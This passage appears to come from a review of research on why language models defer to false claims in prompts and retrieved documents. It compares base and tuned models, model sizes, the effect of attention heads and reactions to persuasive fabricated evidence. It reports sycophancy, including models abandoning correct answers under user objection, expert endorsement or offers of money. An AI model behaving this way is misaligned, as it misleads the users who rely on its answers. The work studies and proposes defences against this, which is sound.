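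Some of the increase may be obedience, because the prompt told the models to choose an answer "based on the document" and instruction tuning teaches models to follow prompts. Han and colleagues also tried a prompt that let the models use their own knowledge if the document seemed wrong. This cut GPT-4o's rate by about 69% but hardly changed the rates of the four tuned models in the table, which is some evidence that obedience isn't the main cause.

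Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, compared models at different stages of training. They tested 13 published versions of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from five lines of development. Some had only been pretrained. Others had also gone through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example responses, or through both that and preference optimisation, in which it learns to favour the better of two responses. They put a one-line claim before each question and measured how much it shifted the model towards the answer named in the claim.

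The base models that Yao and colleagues tested already responded more to some sources than to others. The researchers made ten comparisons between claims, such as a professor's statement and one from a stranger who is nearly always wrong, and checked whether each base model and its final version ranked the two claims the same way. Across five pairs of models and four sets of questions, the rankings agreed in 196 of 200 cases. But the differences between sources were small in the base models. Later training widened them several-fold in the OLMo-2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral models, but not in those built on Llama 3.1.

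Much of the effect came from the mere mention of an answer, not from trust in the source. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" does not endorse B, but it moved models at least half as far towards B as a professor's endorsement did. The models seem to have learned in pretraining to repeat what they have just read, with a modest adjustment for who said it.

### A study that finds little deference in base models

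In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They tested five base models and their tuned versions with seven kinds of misleading cue, including a user's suggested answer, an irrelevant fact and a set of wrongly answered examples. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B switched from a correct answer to the one the cue pointed to 11 times, compared with about 5,950 times for the tuned version. Three other base models switched less than 4% as often as their tuned versions. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B, which switched 5,580 times as a base model and about 3,680 times after tuning. Its developers had used earlier tuned models to filter its pretraining text and write some of it, which might explain the difference, though Gupta and colleagues could not test this.

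These figures are counts of switches rather than flip rates. A base model that answered fewer questions correctly in this format would have had fewer correct answers to lose. Most of the cues are also unlike a document that asserts something false. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B lost 45% of its correct answers in Han and colleagues' simplest test, so it can defer when a paragraph argues for the wrong answer.

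Gupta and colleagues' measurements inside the base models also suggest that the type of cue matters. They ran prompts through each base model and tested whether its internal activity could be used to distinguish the prompts on which the tuned version had switched its answer from those on which it had not. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.70 when the cue was a user's suggested answer and 0.54 when they removed the suggestion. For five other cues, the average was 0.54 with the cue and 0.52 without it. The base models therefore had some internal response to a suggested answer, even though they rarely followed it.

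The two studies' results for that cue still conflict. Yao and colleagues tested four of the same base models and found that they generally changed their answers more often than the tuned versions did when the prompt included "I think the answer is X". Running the base models in a chat format changed the results little, so the format alone probably doesn't explain the conflict.

### Firmer answers after tuning

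A tuned model can change its answers less often than its base version even if claims influence it just as much, because it starts out more certain. De Marez and colleagues measured initial certainty and the influence of claims separately in 23 pairs of base and tuned models. Instruction tuning raised the typical truth margin, which is the model's initial preference for the true answer, by 10.75 in log-odds. False claims typically shifted the tuned models by 2.67 more than the base models, much less than the gain in margin. On identical questions, the share of answers that changed fell from 23.3% to 16.3%.

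The larger push may only reflect a change of scale, since the tuned models' margins were also spread about four times as widely. When De Marez and colleagues measured each model's push relative to the spread of its margins, they could not detect a difference between base and tuned models. Under the most damaging type of claim, tuning made 17 of the 23 models more robust but six less robust, and five of those six had 4 billion parameters or fewer.

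Yao and colleagues found the same increase in certainty, with little gain in accuracy. Tuning multiplied the typical lead of a model's first choice over its second by between two and twenty. On MMLU, the final models typically gave their chosen answer a probability of at least 0.89, though they were right only 57% to 71% of the time. A larger lead makes right answers harder to overturn with false claims, but it also makes wrong answers harder to correct. A lower flip rate after tuning may therefore only mean that a model has become less responsive to any claim, true or false.

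These results seem to conflict with those of Han and colleagues, whose tuned models gave up more correct answers than the base models did. The text the models read may explain the difference. De Marez and colleagues used short endorsements of a wrong answer, while Han and colleagues used a whole paragraph of argument, which could be enough to overcome a tuned model's larger margin. Nobody has yet compared the two kinds of text on the same models and questions.

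Being more certain helps a tuned model much less in conversation. When "I think the answer is X" came before the question, the tuned models in Yao and colleagues' study followed it on 12% to 52% of the questions they knew. When the user said it after the model had answered, they followed it on 61% to 100%. Three of the base models mostly kept their answers when the user merely objected, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", but every tuned version gave in more often than its base. (A fourth base model stopped giving usable answers in conversation.)

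Preference training makes some models give in more often and others less. In the Tülu-3 models, giving in was most common after supervised fine-tuning, and preference optimisation reduced it. In the OLMo-2 models, it increased at every stage. Yao and colleagues conclude that deference to a claim in the prompt comes from pretraining and that giving in to an objection comes from later training. Deference to a claim in the prompt is closer to what happens in most RAG systems, where the model receives the documents before it answers.

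### Documents compared with users

Later training may also change how much a model trusts documents relative to users. Li and colleagues tested this in 27 models from the GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families. They used CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, and a multiple-choice version of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Each question appeared in 13 versions. One contained no claim, four contained a single true or false claim from either a user or a document, and eight contained a claim from each, in every combination of true and false and in both orders. User and document claims were worded from the same templates, so they differed mainly in the label identifying their source.

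For each model and test, Li and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how much each factor multiplies the odds of a correct answer. The factors were whether the model answered correctly without any claim, whether the user and the document each made a claim, and whether those claims were true. The researchers then divided the multiplier for a true claim from the user by the multiplier for a true claim in a document, so a ratio below 1 means that documents had more influence. For the base version of Llama-3-8B on CommonsenseQA, a true claim from the user multiplied the odds by 10.0 and one in a document by 7.8, a ratio of 1.28.

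Models gave more weight to documents than to users in 39 of the 54 combinations of model and test (72%). The preference was usually modest, with an average ratio of 0.90, but ratios ranged from 0.43 to 1.55. When the user and the document contradicted each other, their effects on the model's confidence largely cancelled out.

The ratio uses only true claims, but the resistance rates, which measure how well models resist false ones, also suggest greater trust in documents. On average, models kept 31% of their correct answers when a document asserted a wrong one and 41% when a user did. They also accepted slightly more corrections from documents (90%) than from users (87%). Labeling a claim as a document therefore made models more likely to accept it, whether it was true or false.

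The label mattered much less when the claim was more detailed. The average ratio was 0.85 on CommonsenseQA and 0.84 on GSM8K when the claim simply stated an answer, but 0.97 and 0.99 when GPT-4o had written the claim to fit the question. Real documents usually contain this kind of detail, so the preference for documents may be weaker in practice than in the overall figures.

Post-training, which covers all the training after pretraining, moved the Llama family's average ratio from 1.19 to 0.85, changing a preference for users into one for documents. The Qwen3 average fell from 0.95 to 0.84. Li and colleagues suggest that developers may train models to favour authoritative sources. The results for individual Llama models suggest a different reading:

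| Model and test | Effect of a true user claim on the odds, base → tuned | Effect of a true document claim, base → tuned | User-to-document ratio, base → tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, CommonsenseQA | ×10.0 → ×12.5 | ×7.8 → ×11.4 | 1.28 → 1.09 |
| Llama-3-70B, CommonsenseQA | ×12.9 → ×7.0 | ×10.6 → ×8.1 | 1.22 → 0.86 |
| Llama-3-8B, GSM8K | ×59.8 → ×12.1 | ×49.9 → ×18.5 | 1.20 → 0.65 |
| Llama-3-70B, GSM8K | ×42.6 → ×4.1 | ×53.3 → ×6.0 | 0.80 → 0.68 |

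In three of the four rows, the influence of documents fell after tuning, but the influence of users fell even more, so the ratio fell too. That drop is not evidence that training taught these models to trust documents more.

### Opposite effects in two families

Whether post-training makes a model rely more on its memory or on the supplied text seems to depend on the developer's methods. Fouilhé and colleagues put false sentences like the one about London before questions about capitals and five other kinds of fact. The table shows how post-training changed the share of answers that came from memory, in percentage points.

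| Kind of fact | Qwen3 | Ministral-3 Instruct | Ministral-3 Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | −10.0 | +41.4 | −13.8 |
| Athletes' sports | −11.8 | +7.1 | −3.0 |
| Authors of books | −11.4 | +38.0 | +4.5 |
| Company headquarters | +0.1 | +12.1 | −2.4 |
| Company founders | −11.1 | +17.1 | +2.8 |
| Official languages | −31.8 | +10.0 | −18.1 |
| Average | −12.7 | +20.9 | −5.0 |

Post-training made Qwen3 rely less on memory and Ministral-3 Instruct rely more on it. The two tuned versions of Ministral-3 also moved in opposite directions on average, even though Fouilhé and colleagues compared both with the same base models, so differences in pretraining can't be the whole explanation. The averages also hide very large changes in individual models. On questions about who wrote a book, reliance on memory fell by 59.8 points in the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and rose by 61.6 points in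 the Ministral-3 Instruct model of the same size.

Fouilhé and colleagues gave every model the same plain text, without the chat format that tuned models normally receive. They also limited answers to ten tokens, which stopped the reasoning models from working through the question first. These choices make the comparison consistent but less like ordinary use. The wording of the question mattered more than post-training did. Qwen3-14B never answered from memory in the standard format, but it did so 95% of the time when the opening "Of course, the capital of Poland is" replaced the question. With another wording, the average effects of post-training might have been quite different.

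The difference between families may come partly from their instruction-tuning examples. Lee, Yoon and colleagues, in *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, found that models tuned on examples with accompanying text rely more on the text they receive and less on what they have memorised. Such examples may be uncommon. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) reports that few instructions in three tuning datasets depended on text supplied by the user, and suggests that models therefore learn to give such text less weight.

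Training examples that include a document can still teach a model to ignore it. In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2025) found that reliance on the supplied text rose at first during instruction tuning, as expected, and then fell. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) attributes the fall to examples whose answers the model already knows. If a training example includes a page about Poland and asks for the country's capital, the model can answer Warsaw without using the page, and training on that answer strengthens its memory. The model can't take this shortcut when the answer appears only in the page.

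Different mixtures of training examples could explain why Ministral-3 Instruct came to rely more on memory and Qwen3 less, but nobody has shown that their developers used different mixtures. To test this explanation, researchers would need to tune the same base model on several mixtures and measure how each resulting model responds to true and false documents. Both kinds of documents are needed because a mixture that strengthens reliance on memory would presumably also make a model less receptive to corrections.

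### Where the two answers separate

A language model processes its input through a series of layers, each of which revises the output of the one before. To see when a model starts to favour one answer, Fouilhé and colleagues used a technique called the logit lens, which converts a layer's output into word probabilities as if it were the last layer. At each layer they calculated

gap = log P(answer in the text) − log P(memorised answer)

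A positive gap means the layer favours the supplied text. In every family, the two answers separated clearly only in the second half of the network. Gupta and colleagues similarly found that the difference between switching answers and keeping them was easiest to detect between 55% and 74% of the way through their tuned models. These results show where the preference becomes detectable, but earlier layers may have contributed to it in ways the methods don't pick up.

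Other researchers have looked for the components responsible, and many of them study attention heads, which carry information between words. *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) distinguishes memory heads, which promote the memorised answer, from context heads, which promote the answer in the text, and argues that the two groups have separate roles. If that were so, an engineer could protect a model against false documents by switching off its context heads.

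Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, found that the roles are not so fixed. They switched off heads in Gemma-2B, a small base model, and measured how the probability of each answer changed. In one test the prompt contained a single false sentence about a capital, and in the other a coherent paragraph supported the same kind of falsehood. Of the four heads they ranked as most influential with the single sentence, two had the opposite effect with the paragraph:

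| Head switched off | Change in probability of the false answer: one sentence | Change: coherent paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 8, head 0 | +0.18 | +0.04 |
| Layer 15, head 6 | +0.16 | +0.08 |
| Layer 9, head 3 | +0.13 | −0.17 |
| Layer 13, head 5 | +0.11 | −0.13 |

Switching off the third head makes the model more likely to follow the text in its prompt when that text is a single sentence, but less likely when it is a fluent paragraph, so testing only single sentences would be misleading. Li, Chen and Tong attribute the reversal to the input that a head receives from earlier layers, which changes with the prompt. Their mathematical analysis of a simplified network suggests that ordinary training encourages such mixed roles, because a model learns both to recall facts and to use the text in its prompt, and the same head can help with both.

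Changes to several heads can also interfere with one another. With the misleading paragraph in the prompt, Gemma gave the correct answer a probability of 0.03. Switching off the head whose removal helped most raised this to 0.12, and switching off the top three raised it to 0.24. Switching off the top ten raised it only to 0.14, although each of the ten had helped when switched off alone. Altering an early head changes the input to later ones, so their effects may no longer match what the researchers measured one head at a time.

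Li, Chen and Tong designed JuICE to avoid both problems. It selects only heads whose effect is consistent across different kinds of conflict, then runs the model twice on each prompt. The first run records the outputs of those heads, and the second adds scaled copies of them, so changing one head can't distort the output recorded from another. In their tests, this almost completely reversed the models' tendency to give the false answer, even after a coherent paragraph. *Where Knowledge Collides* also found the method effective with few heads when the conflict was within a model's own memory. It tentatively suggests that models have no single circuit for settling conflicts. Several circuits may each retrieve a different answer, and the prompt determines which one produces the strongest signal.

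A change that works for one kind of misleading text may not work for another. Gupta and colleagues found a separate pattern of internal activity for each misleading cue they tested, and in Llama the patterns for a user's suggestion and for a false earlier answer by the assistant pointed in opposing directions. Subtracting a cue's pattern restored only 7% to 20% of the correct answers that the cue had overturned, at a strength that preserved at least 90% of the other correct answers.

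Methods like JuICE would leave the main problem unsolved even if they were fully reliable. JuICE can move a model towards its memory or towards the supplied text, but the user has to choose which, and the right choice depends on whether the document is true. The weight-pruning experiment by Shapira and colleagues had a similar drawback. It made two models less likely to accept a user's mistakes, but also less likely to accept corrections from a credible source.

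## Larger models and plain false statements

When a prompt contains a false statement with no argument or supporting detail, larger models, which have more weights (also called parameters), generally keep the right answer more often than smaller ones instead of deferring to the statement. Some of this advantage exists because larger models can usually answer more questions correctly without the added text. The advantage also varies greatly with the model family and the wording of the prompt.

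### Thirty-one models and six kinds of fact

Yu and colleagues tested sentences like "The capital of Poland is London" on models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. Their results suggested that larger models answered from memory more often, although they did not state this as a finding. Fouilhé and colleagues repeated the experiment on 31 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters, and added five other kinds of fact. For each kind, they calculated the rank correlation between a model's size and the share of its answers that came from memory. This correlation is +1 if the share always rises with size, and close to 0 if the two are unrelated.

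| Kind of fact | Average share of answers from memory | Rank correlation with size |
|---|---|---|
| Capitals | 30% | +0.48 |
| Official languages | 58% | +0.43 |
| Athletes' sports | 22% | +0.80 |
| Authors of books | 18% | +0.81 |
| Company headquarters | 7% | +0.77 |
| Company founders | 7% | +0.81 |
| All six | 24% | +0.53 |

The two weakest correlations are for the facts that most of the models could recall. Without a false sentence in the prompt, models with at least 1.4 billion parameters recalled 85% or more of the capitals and official languages. By contrast, the GPT-2 models and the Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters recalled none of the books' authors. A model that hasn't learned who wrote a book can't answer from memory, whatever the prompt contains, so larger models score higher on these questions just by having learned more of the answers. Across all six kinds of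 fact, recall rose from 13% in the smallest Pythia model to 53% in the largest.

The correlations of about +0.8 therefore partly reflect how much the models have learned. The correlations for capitals and languages are better evidence that larger models are more likely to keep an answer they have learned. Even these may be slightly too high, because Fouilhé and colleagues did not limit the test to facts that each model had recalled without the false sentence.

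Model size also matters much less than model family. In the published results for capitals, Qwen3-32B answered from memory about 12% of the time, while the 3-billion-parameter Ministral-3 Instruct did so about 87% of the time. Within the Pythia family, the 2.8-billion-parameter model answered from memory on about 64% of prompts and the 12-billion-parameter model on 44%.

Changing the wording of the question had an even larger effect, up to 95 percentage points in Qwen3-14B. The paper's abstract gives 80 points, which may come from a test on the Pythia models alone. In those models, the largest difference between wordings grew from 23 points in the smallest model to 90 in the largest. A correlation with model size might therefore be weaker or stronger with a different wording.

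### Why larger models remember more

In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) examined how a model's recall depends on its size and on how common a subject is. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, then checked the details of every reference against online catalogues. For the 16 models in their main analysis, the following formula accounted for 60% of the variation in quality:

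quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

P is the number of parameters, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and α, β and γ are constants fitted to the data. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. S stands in for how often the topic appeared in the training data, which the researchers could not observe. Within single model families, the formula accounted for 74% to 94% of the variation.

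The proposed explanation is that a model has to store more facts than it has dimensions, so the facts overlap, and when the model recalls one, the others interfere. In a model with N dimensions, two unrelated facts typically overlap by about 1/√N, so a larger model has less interference. The model recalls a fact when its signal exceeds the interference, and facts that appeared more often in training have a stronger signal. A larger model can therefore recall rarer facts.

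The same account might explain why larger models keep facts that smaller models also know. If a fact's signal exceeds the interference by a wider margin in larger models, a false sentence would be less likely to override it. Smith and colleagues did not test this, and they describe their data as consistent with the account rather than as proof of it.

The frequency results from Fouilhé and colleagues only partly fit this explanation. Of the 31 models, 17 answered from memory clearly more often for countries whose names are mentioned frequently. Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B showed no such effect. Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that models trained on enormous amounts of text may have learned a lot even about obscure countries. But Qwen3-14B answered from memory on only about 1% of these prompts, so its rate could barely differ between frequently and rarely mentioned countries.

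### False sentences and stray words

Language models also tend to favour words simply because they appeared in the prompt. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, named this tendency contextual entrainment. They found that even a random word, such as "Promotion", became more probable as the answer to an unrelated question. The probabilities of words from the prompt often rose 10- to 100-fold, though usually from less than one in a thousand.

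In April 2026, Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, measured how entrainment changes with size in two families of base models. They tested seven Cerebras-GPT models, with 111 million to 13 billion parameters, and six Pythia models, with 410 million to 12 billion. Before a model calculates probabilities, it gives every token a score, called a logit. Entrainment, E, is the rise in the wrong answer's score when a text containing that answer comes before the question:

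E = score of the wrong answer with the text − its score without the text

The researchers then fitted a power law, E = a × Nᵇ, where N is the number of parameters. Entrainment decreases as models get larger if b is negative and increases if b is positive.

| Text before "The capital of Germany is" | b, Cerebras-GPT | b, Pythia |
|---|---|---|
| False statement: "The capital of Germany is Munich." | −0.330 | −0.258 |
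| Related true statement: "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris." | −0.135 | −0.089 |
| Irrelevant true statement: "The water is warm." | +0.091 | +0.078 |
| Random word: "Calculator." | +0.217 | +0.156 |

Making a model ten times larger multiplies E by 10ᵇ. In the Cerebras-GPT family, this roughly halves the entrainment caused by a false statement and increases the entrainment caused by a random word by about 65%. From the smallest model to the largest, the boost to the false answer fell from 9.69 to 2.30, while the boost to the random word rose from 0.82 to 1.97.

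Kukreja and colleagues suggest that larger models are better both at repeating patterns in the prompt, whatever they mean, and at filtering out content that conflicts with what they know. The word "Calculator" makes no claim that could conflict with the model's knowledge, so only the copying increases with size. The sentence about Munich does conflict with that knowledge, and the improvement in filtering outweighs the improvement in copying. This is an interpretation of the models' outputs, since the study did not examine their internal workings.

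A test by Fouilhé and colleagues offers some support for it. They changed the false sentence to a denial, such as "The capital of Poland is not London." The smallest Pythia model still preferred the city in the sentence 97% of the time, almost exactly as often as without the "not". For the largest Pythia model, the denial reduced the rate from 51% to 9%. The small model seems to have copied the city regardless of the sentence's meaning, whereas the meaning had a large effect on the bigger model's answer.

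The increase in copying sounds more harmful than it is. The published averages for Cerebras-GPT show the truth margin and how far each text pushed it towards the false answer:

| Added text | Model size | Margin before | Push | Margin after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False statement | 111 million | 0.97 | 6.50 | −5.53 |
| False statement | 13 billion | 2.10 | 1.07 | 1.03 |
| Random word | 111 million | 6.27 | 0.73 | 5.54 |
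| Random word | 13 billion | 10.42 | 2.18 | 8.24 |

A random word pushed the largest model three times as far as the smallest, but the largest model started with a much wider margin, so its right answer still ended up further ahead than the smallest model's. A false statement left the wrong answer ahead, on average, in every model except the largest. Most of the improvement with size came from false statements pushing larger models less. Nearly all of that reduction had occurred by 1.3 billion parameters, where the push was down to 1.11. The Pythia results suggest the same pattern, although the published Pythia margins don't match the scores for the separate answers.

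*Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (Liu and Chu, 2026) measured how much more likely a model became to repeat a whole sentence after reading it in the prompt, using 20 models of different sizes from the Llama 2, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. This effect was generally weaker in larger models, but for false statements about the subject of the question it was slightly stronger.

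The two results are less contradictory than they seem, because Liu and Chu averaged over every token in the sentence, whereas Kukreja and colleagues scored only the wrong answer. After reading "Tokyo is part of France", a model may become more likely to use the phrase "Tokyo is part of" without becoming more likely to end it with "France". Still, the newer results are a reason not to extend the power laws from Cerebras-GPT and Pythia, both released in 2023, to current models.

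### Experts, strangers and bribes

The other main evidence on size comes from prompts in which a person endorses the false answer. *PARROT* (Celebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni, 2025) gave 22 models 1,302 multiple-choice questions, with and without a message in which a supposed expert confidently endorsed a wrong option. Its main measure, the follow rate, is the share of all questions on which the model chose that option after seeing the message, including questions it had answered wrongly without it. The published counts also allow an estimate of the flip rate.

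| Model | Follow rate | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 94% | 93% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 36% | 25% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 79% | 72% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 52% | 39% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 40% | 30% |
| GPT-4 | 80% | 75% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 18% | 10% |
| GPT-5 | 4% | 1% |

Within the Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 families, both rates fell steadily with size. The OpenAI results are harder to explain by size. GPT-4o-mini gave up far fewer correct answers than GPT-4, although it is presumably much smaller (OpenAI has not published the models' sizes). Changes in training between the two are a more likely cause.

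To tell whether larger models judge claims better or just resist them more, a test needs true claims as well as false ones. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2026) used both. It gave 14 instruction-tuned models about 42,600 short-answer questions and had the user suggest a right or wrong answer. Larger models gave up fewer correct answers when the user was wrong. Most of the improvement came between 1 and 10 billion parameters, with little beyond that. Except in the Ministral family, larger models also accepted more corrections when the user was right, so they weren't simply resisting all suggestions. When both the model's first answer and the user's suggestion were wrong, larger models were no better at finding the right answer.

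In June 2026, De Marez and colleagues tested 56 models from six families, with 0.3 to 32 billion parameters. Each question had two options, the truth and a plausible falsehood. The models faced 13 kinds of pressure, eight of which endorsed the false answer. The other five were controls that described the user or offered a reward without naming an answer.

| Message added to the question | Flip rate |
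|---|---|
| An expert endorses the false answer | 55% |
| A random person endorses it | 46% |
| The user offers money for it | 33% |
| The majority endorses it | 21% |
| The user believes it, from very unsure to very sure | 17%, 24%, 34%, 47% |
| Each of the five controls | Under 1% |

The models gave more weight to confident users than to hesitant ones, which is reasonable if confidence is evidence of knowledge. Their response to bribes was not reasonable, since an offer of money has no bearing on which answer is true. Oddly, one random person changed more than twice as many answers as a majority did, though the wording of the two messages may have contributed. Seo and colleagues similarly found that an outside expert had a strong influence. Whether users called themselves experts made almost no difference.

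De Marez and colleagues compared models by each one's flip rate under the message that affected it most. A regression on size, tuning and family explained roughly 59% of the differences between models. Size, alone or through its interaction with instruction tuning, accounted for about 63% of that explained share. Both estimates are imprecise because there were only 56 models.

Tuning affected small and large models differently. It made six of the 23 models less robust, all of them small except Qwen3-14B. Among pairs below 7 billion parameters, tuning typically raised the worst flip rate by 42 points when it did harm and lowered it by only 9 when it helped. Someone choosing a small model therefore can't assume that the tuned version will be more robust.

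### Flat flip rates in base models

Flip rates fell with size in the instruction-tuned models but showed no clear trend in the base models. To find out why, De Marez and colleagues compared the smallest and largest models in each family, using only questions on which both models preferred the truth before the false claim was introduced. The table gives the median change in log-odds from the smallest model to the largest.

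| From smallest to largest model | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Change in truth margin | +2.88 | +7.68 |
| Change in push | +0.85 | −1.44 |
| Change in margin after the claim | +2.19 | +9.55 |

In the tuned models, the margin grew with model size and the push shrank, and both changes protected the right answer. The larger model had the higher margin after the claim in 94% of comparisons. In the base models, the margin grew less than half as much, and false claims pushed the larger models slightly further. The larger model still had the higher margin after the claim in 81% of comparisons.

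A larger model can have a higher average margin after a false claim and still flip just as often, because it flips whenever the push from the claim exceeds its margin on that question. Suppose a small base model has margins of 2 and 4 on two questions, and a false claim pushes it by 3 on each. It flips on the first question and keeps its answer on the second with a margin of 1. A larger model has margins of 7 and 5, and the claim pushes it by 4 and 6. It keeps its answer on the first question with a margin of 3 and flips on the second, where the push exceeds its margin by 1. The average margin after the claim is 0 for the small model and 1 for the larger one, but each model flips on one of the two questions.

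In the real data, the gains and losses were unequal. Among the questions that both base models could already answer correctly, 716 flipped only the smaller model and 129 flipped only the larger one, so the larger model had a lower flip rate on these shared questions. The overall trend is probably flat because it covers every question each model could answer. Larger models can answer more of the difficult questions, but some of those answers may be easier to flip. This could offset the larger models' lower flip rate on more familiar facts.

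De Marez and colleagues also simulated what would happen if base and tuned models of the same size had the same average margins and pushes. Equalizing these averages removed about 80% of the interaction between size and tuning, so other differences between the two kinds of model explain little of why tuning helps large models more than small ones.

The push increased slightly with size among these base models but fell sharply in the Cerebras-GPT results. The range of model sizes may explain the difference, since almost all of the fall occurred below 1.3 billion parameters, where De Marez and colleagues had few models. The prompts also differed, with a person endorsing the false answer in only one of the studies.

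These results come from short claims made by people, and De Marez and colleagues used questions with only two options. A retrieved passage can repeat a claim, add details and give reasons for it, and larger models may then lose their advantage. When Fouilhé and colleagues put the false sentence in the prompt twice instead of once, Pythia models of every size favoured the false answer 85% to 97% of the time.

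A fluent passage of about 120 tokens had a similar effect on the Qwen3 base models. After a single false sentence, the smallest gave the false answer 89% of the time and the largest only 40%. After the passage, the rates were 95% and 96%.

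## Larger models and persuasive false evidence

Larger models outperform smaller ones most clearly when the false claim is short. When the false text also gives reasons or examples, much of that advantage disappears, and two studies from 2026 report that larger models do slightly worse. Fouilhé and colleagues found that all 31 of their models followed the text more often when it was a fluent passage rather than a single false sentence. The median increase was 19 percentage points, and the increases ranged from 1 to 57. In Yigit-Sert's study, false explanations overturned GPT-4o's correct answers about as often as they overturned those of the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B.

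### Evidence that is hard to disprove

In *The Facade of Truth*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models would believe false claims that came with convincing support. They had GPT-4.1 write false claims based on real news articles, at three levels of difficulty. An easy claim contained an obvious error, a medium one mixed true and false details, and a hard one stayed close to the article but distorted its meaning. Using 200 articles in each of eight subject areas produced 4,800 claims.

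GPT-4.1 also wrote the supporting evidence, with separate roles for drafting three short pieces per claim, judging whether they seemed authentic, and revising them in response. For a claim that a solar eclipse would disrupt mobile phones across Latin America, the finished evidence described interviews with astronomers on Chilean television, which a model without a search tool can't check. Two misinformation specialists rated the credibility of 200 pieces from their own knowledge, and 89.5% scored at least 3 out of 5.

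Each model then rated its belief in the claim from 1 (strong distrust) to 5 (strong trust). Wan and colleagues count a score of 3 or less as rejecting the claim. The table shows the results for the hard claims after three rounds of revision.

| Model | Belief without evidence | Belief with evidence | Rise | Claims rejected, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.94 | 3.91 | 1.97 | 95% → 26% |
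| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.39 | 4.07 | 1.68 | 85% → 20% |
| Llama-3-8B | 2.00 | 3.39 | 1.39 | 90% → 35% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.90 | 3.69 | 1.79 | 100% → 26% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 2.56 | 3.85 | 1.29 | 96% → 17% |
| Qwen-turbo, reasoning | 2.03 | 4.05 | 2.02 | 96% → 29% |
| Qwen-turbo, no reasoning | 2.09 | 3.36 | 1.27 | 98% → 55% |

Across all three levels of difficulty, the evidence raised belief scores by an average of about 1.6 points, or 93%. The percentage is hard to interpret because the scale starts at 1, so moving from the lowest score to the next doubles a model's "belief".

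Supporting text had this effect only when it was plausible. The unrevised drafts resembled casual social media comments and slightly lowered GPT-5's belief in the hard claims, from 1.94 to 1.72. Drafts revised once raised it to 3.57. They were also nearly twice as long, so length may explain part of the difference.

The test's design probably inflates the rise. The prompt asked models to judge each claim "based on the provided evidence", even when it provided none. This gave models a reason to score a claim low without evidence and high with convincing evidence, regardless of what they would have said if asked directly. Wan and colleagues also didn't check whether each model knew the facts behind a claim. If a model had never learned about an event, and specialists found the evidence credible, some increase in belief was reasonable.

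The easy claims are a better test of undue deference, because general knowledge should be enough to reject them. GPT-5 rejected 99.6% of them when shown no evidence, but only 63.0% when shown false evidence.

Wan and colleagues also tested whether the evidence affected practical advice. They took 800 claims on which the evidence had misled GPT-5 and asked the models related everyday questions, such as whether to get vaccinated. The evidence changed GPT-5's advice in 29% of cases and Qwen2.5-72B's in 37.6%. These rates would presumably be lower on claims chosen at random.

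### Did the larger model take in more?

Wan and colleagues conclude, mainly from comparing the two Qwen2.5 models, that greater size can make a model more susceptible to persuasive false evidence. After reading the evidence, the 72-billion-parameter model gave scores on average 4.8% higher than the 32-billion-parameter model did. The researchers suggest that larger models are better at integrating what they read, which makes them more adaptable but also easier to mislead, and that sycophancy may add to the effect.

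The scores without evidence count against this explanation. The larger model already gave the false claims more credence, and the evidence then raised its scores by less, about 1.4 points on average compared with 1.8 for the smaller model. If it had integrated the evidence more strongly, its scores should have risen more. (It had slightly less room to rise, but neither model was near the top of the scale.)

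The larger model's rejection rate for hard claims nevertheless fell further. Its scores started closer to the cut-off, so a smaller rise moved more of them past it. A model with a small truth margin changes its answer after a modest push for the same reason.

Two models are too few to establish a trend, and the other comparisons don't establish one either. Llama-3-8B ended with lower scores than either Qwen2.5 model, but it belongs to a different family. GPT-5 ended with slightly lower scores than GPT-3.5 Turbo at every level of difficulty, although its scores rose more on the medium and hard claims.

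Wan and colleagues have better evidence on reasoning, because they tested Qwen-turbo with reasoning switched on and off. With reasoning on, the model's scores after reading the evidence were 23.1% higher on average. They suggest that reasoning models build on the premises they receive and attend more to whether the premises fit together than to whether they are true. Reasoning might also just have made the model follow more closely the instruction to rely on the evidence.

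### Warnings about intent

Wan and colleagues propose a remedy called Deceptive Intent Shielding, in which a second model reads the claim and the evidence and explains how the evidence might influence a reader's beliefs. The second model's warning then appears before the evidence in the prompt of the model that judges the claim.

Warnings from GPT-4.1 lowered belief scores by 31.8% on average, those from GPT-5 by about 17%, and those from Qwen2.5-72B by 11.0%. On the hard claims, GPT-4.1's warnings raised the share that GPT-5 rejected from 26% to 64%. But GPT-4.1 had also written the evidence, which may have made it unusually good at spotting the flaws in it, so the results for warnings from GPT-5 and Qwen2.5-72B are a better guide to how the method would work on evidence from an unknown source.

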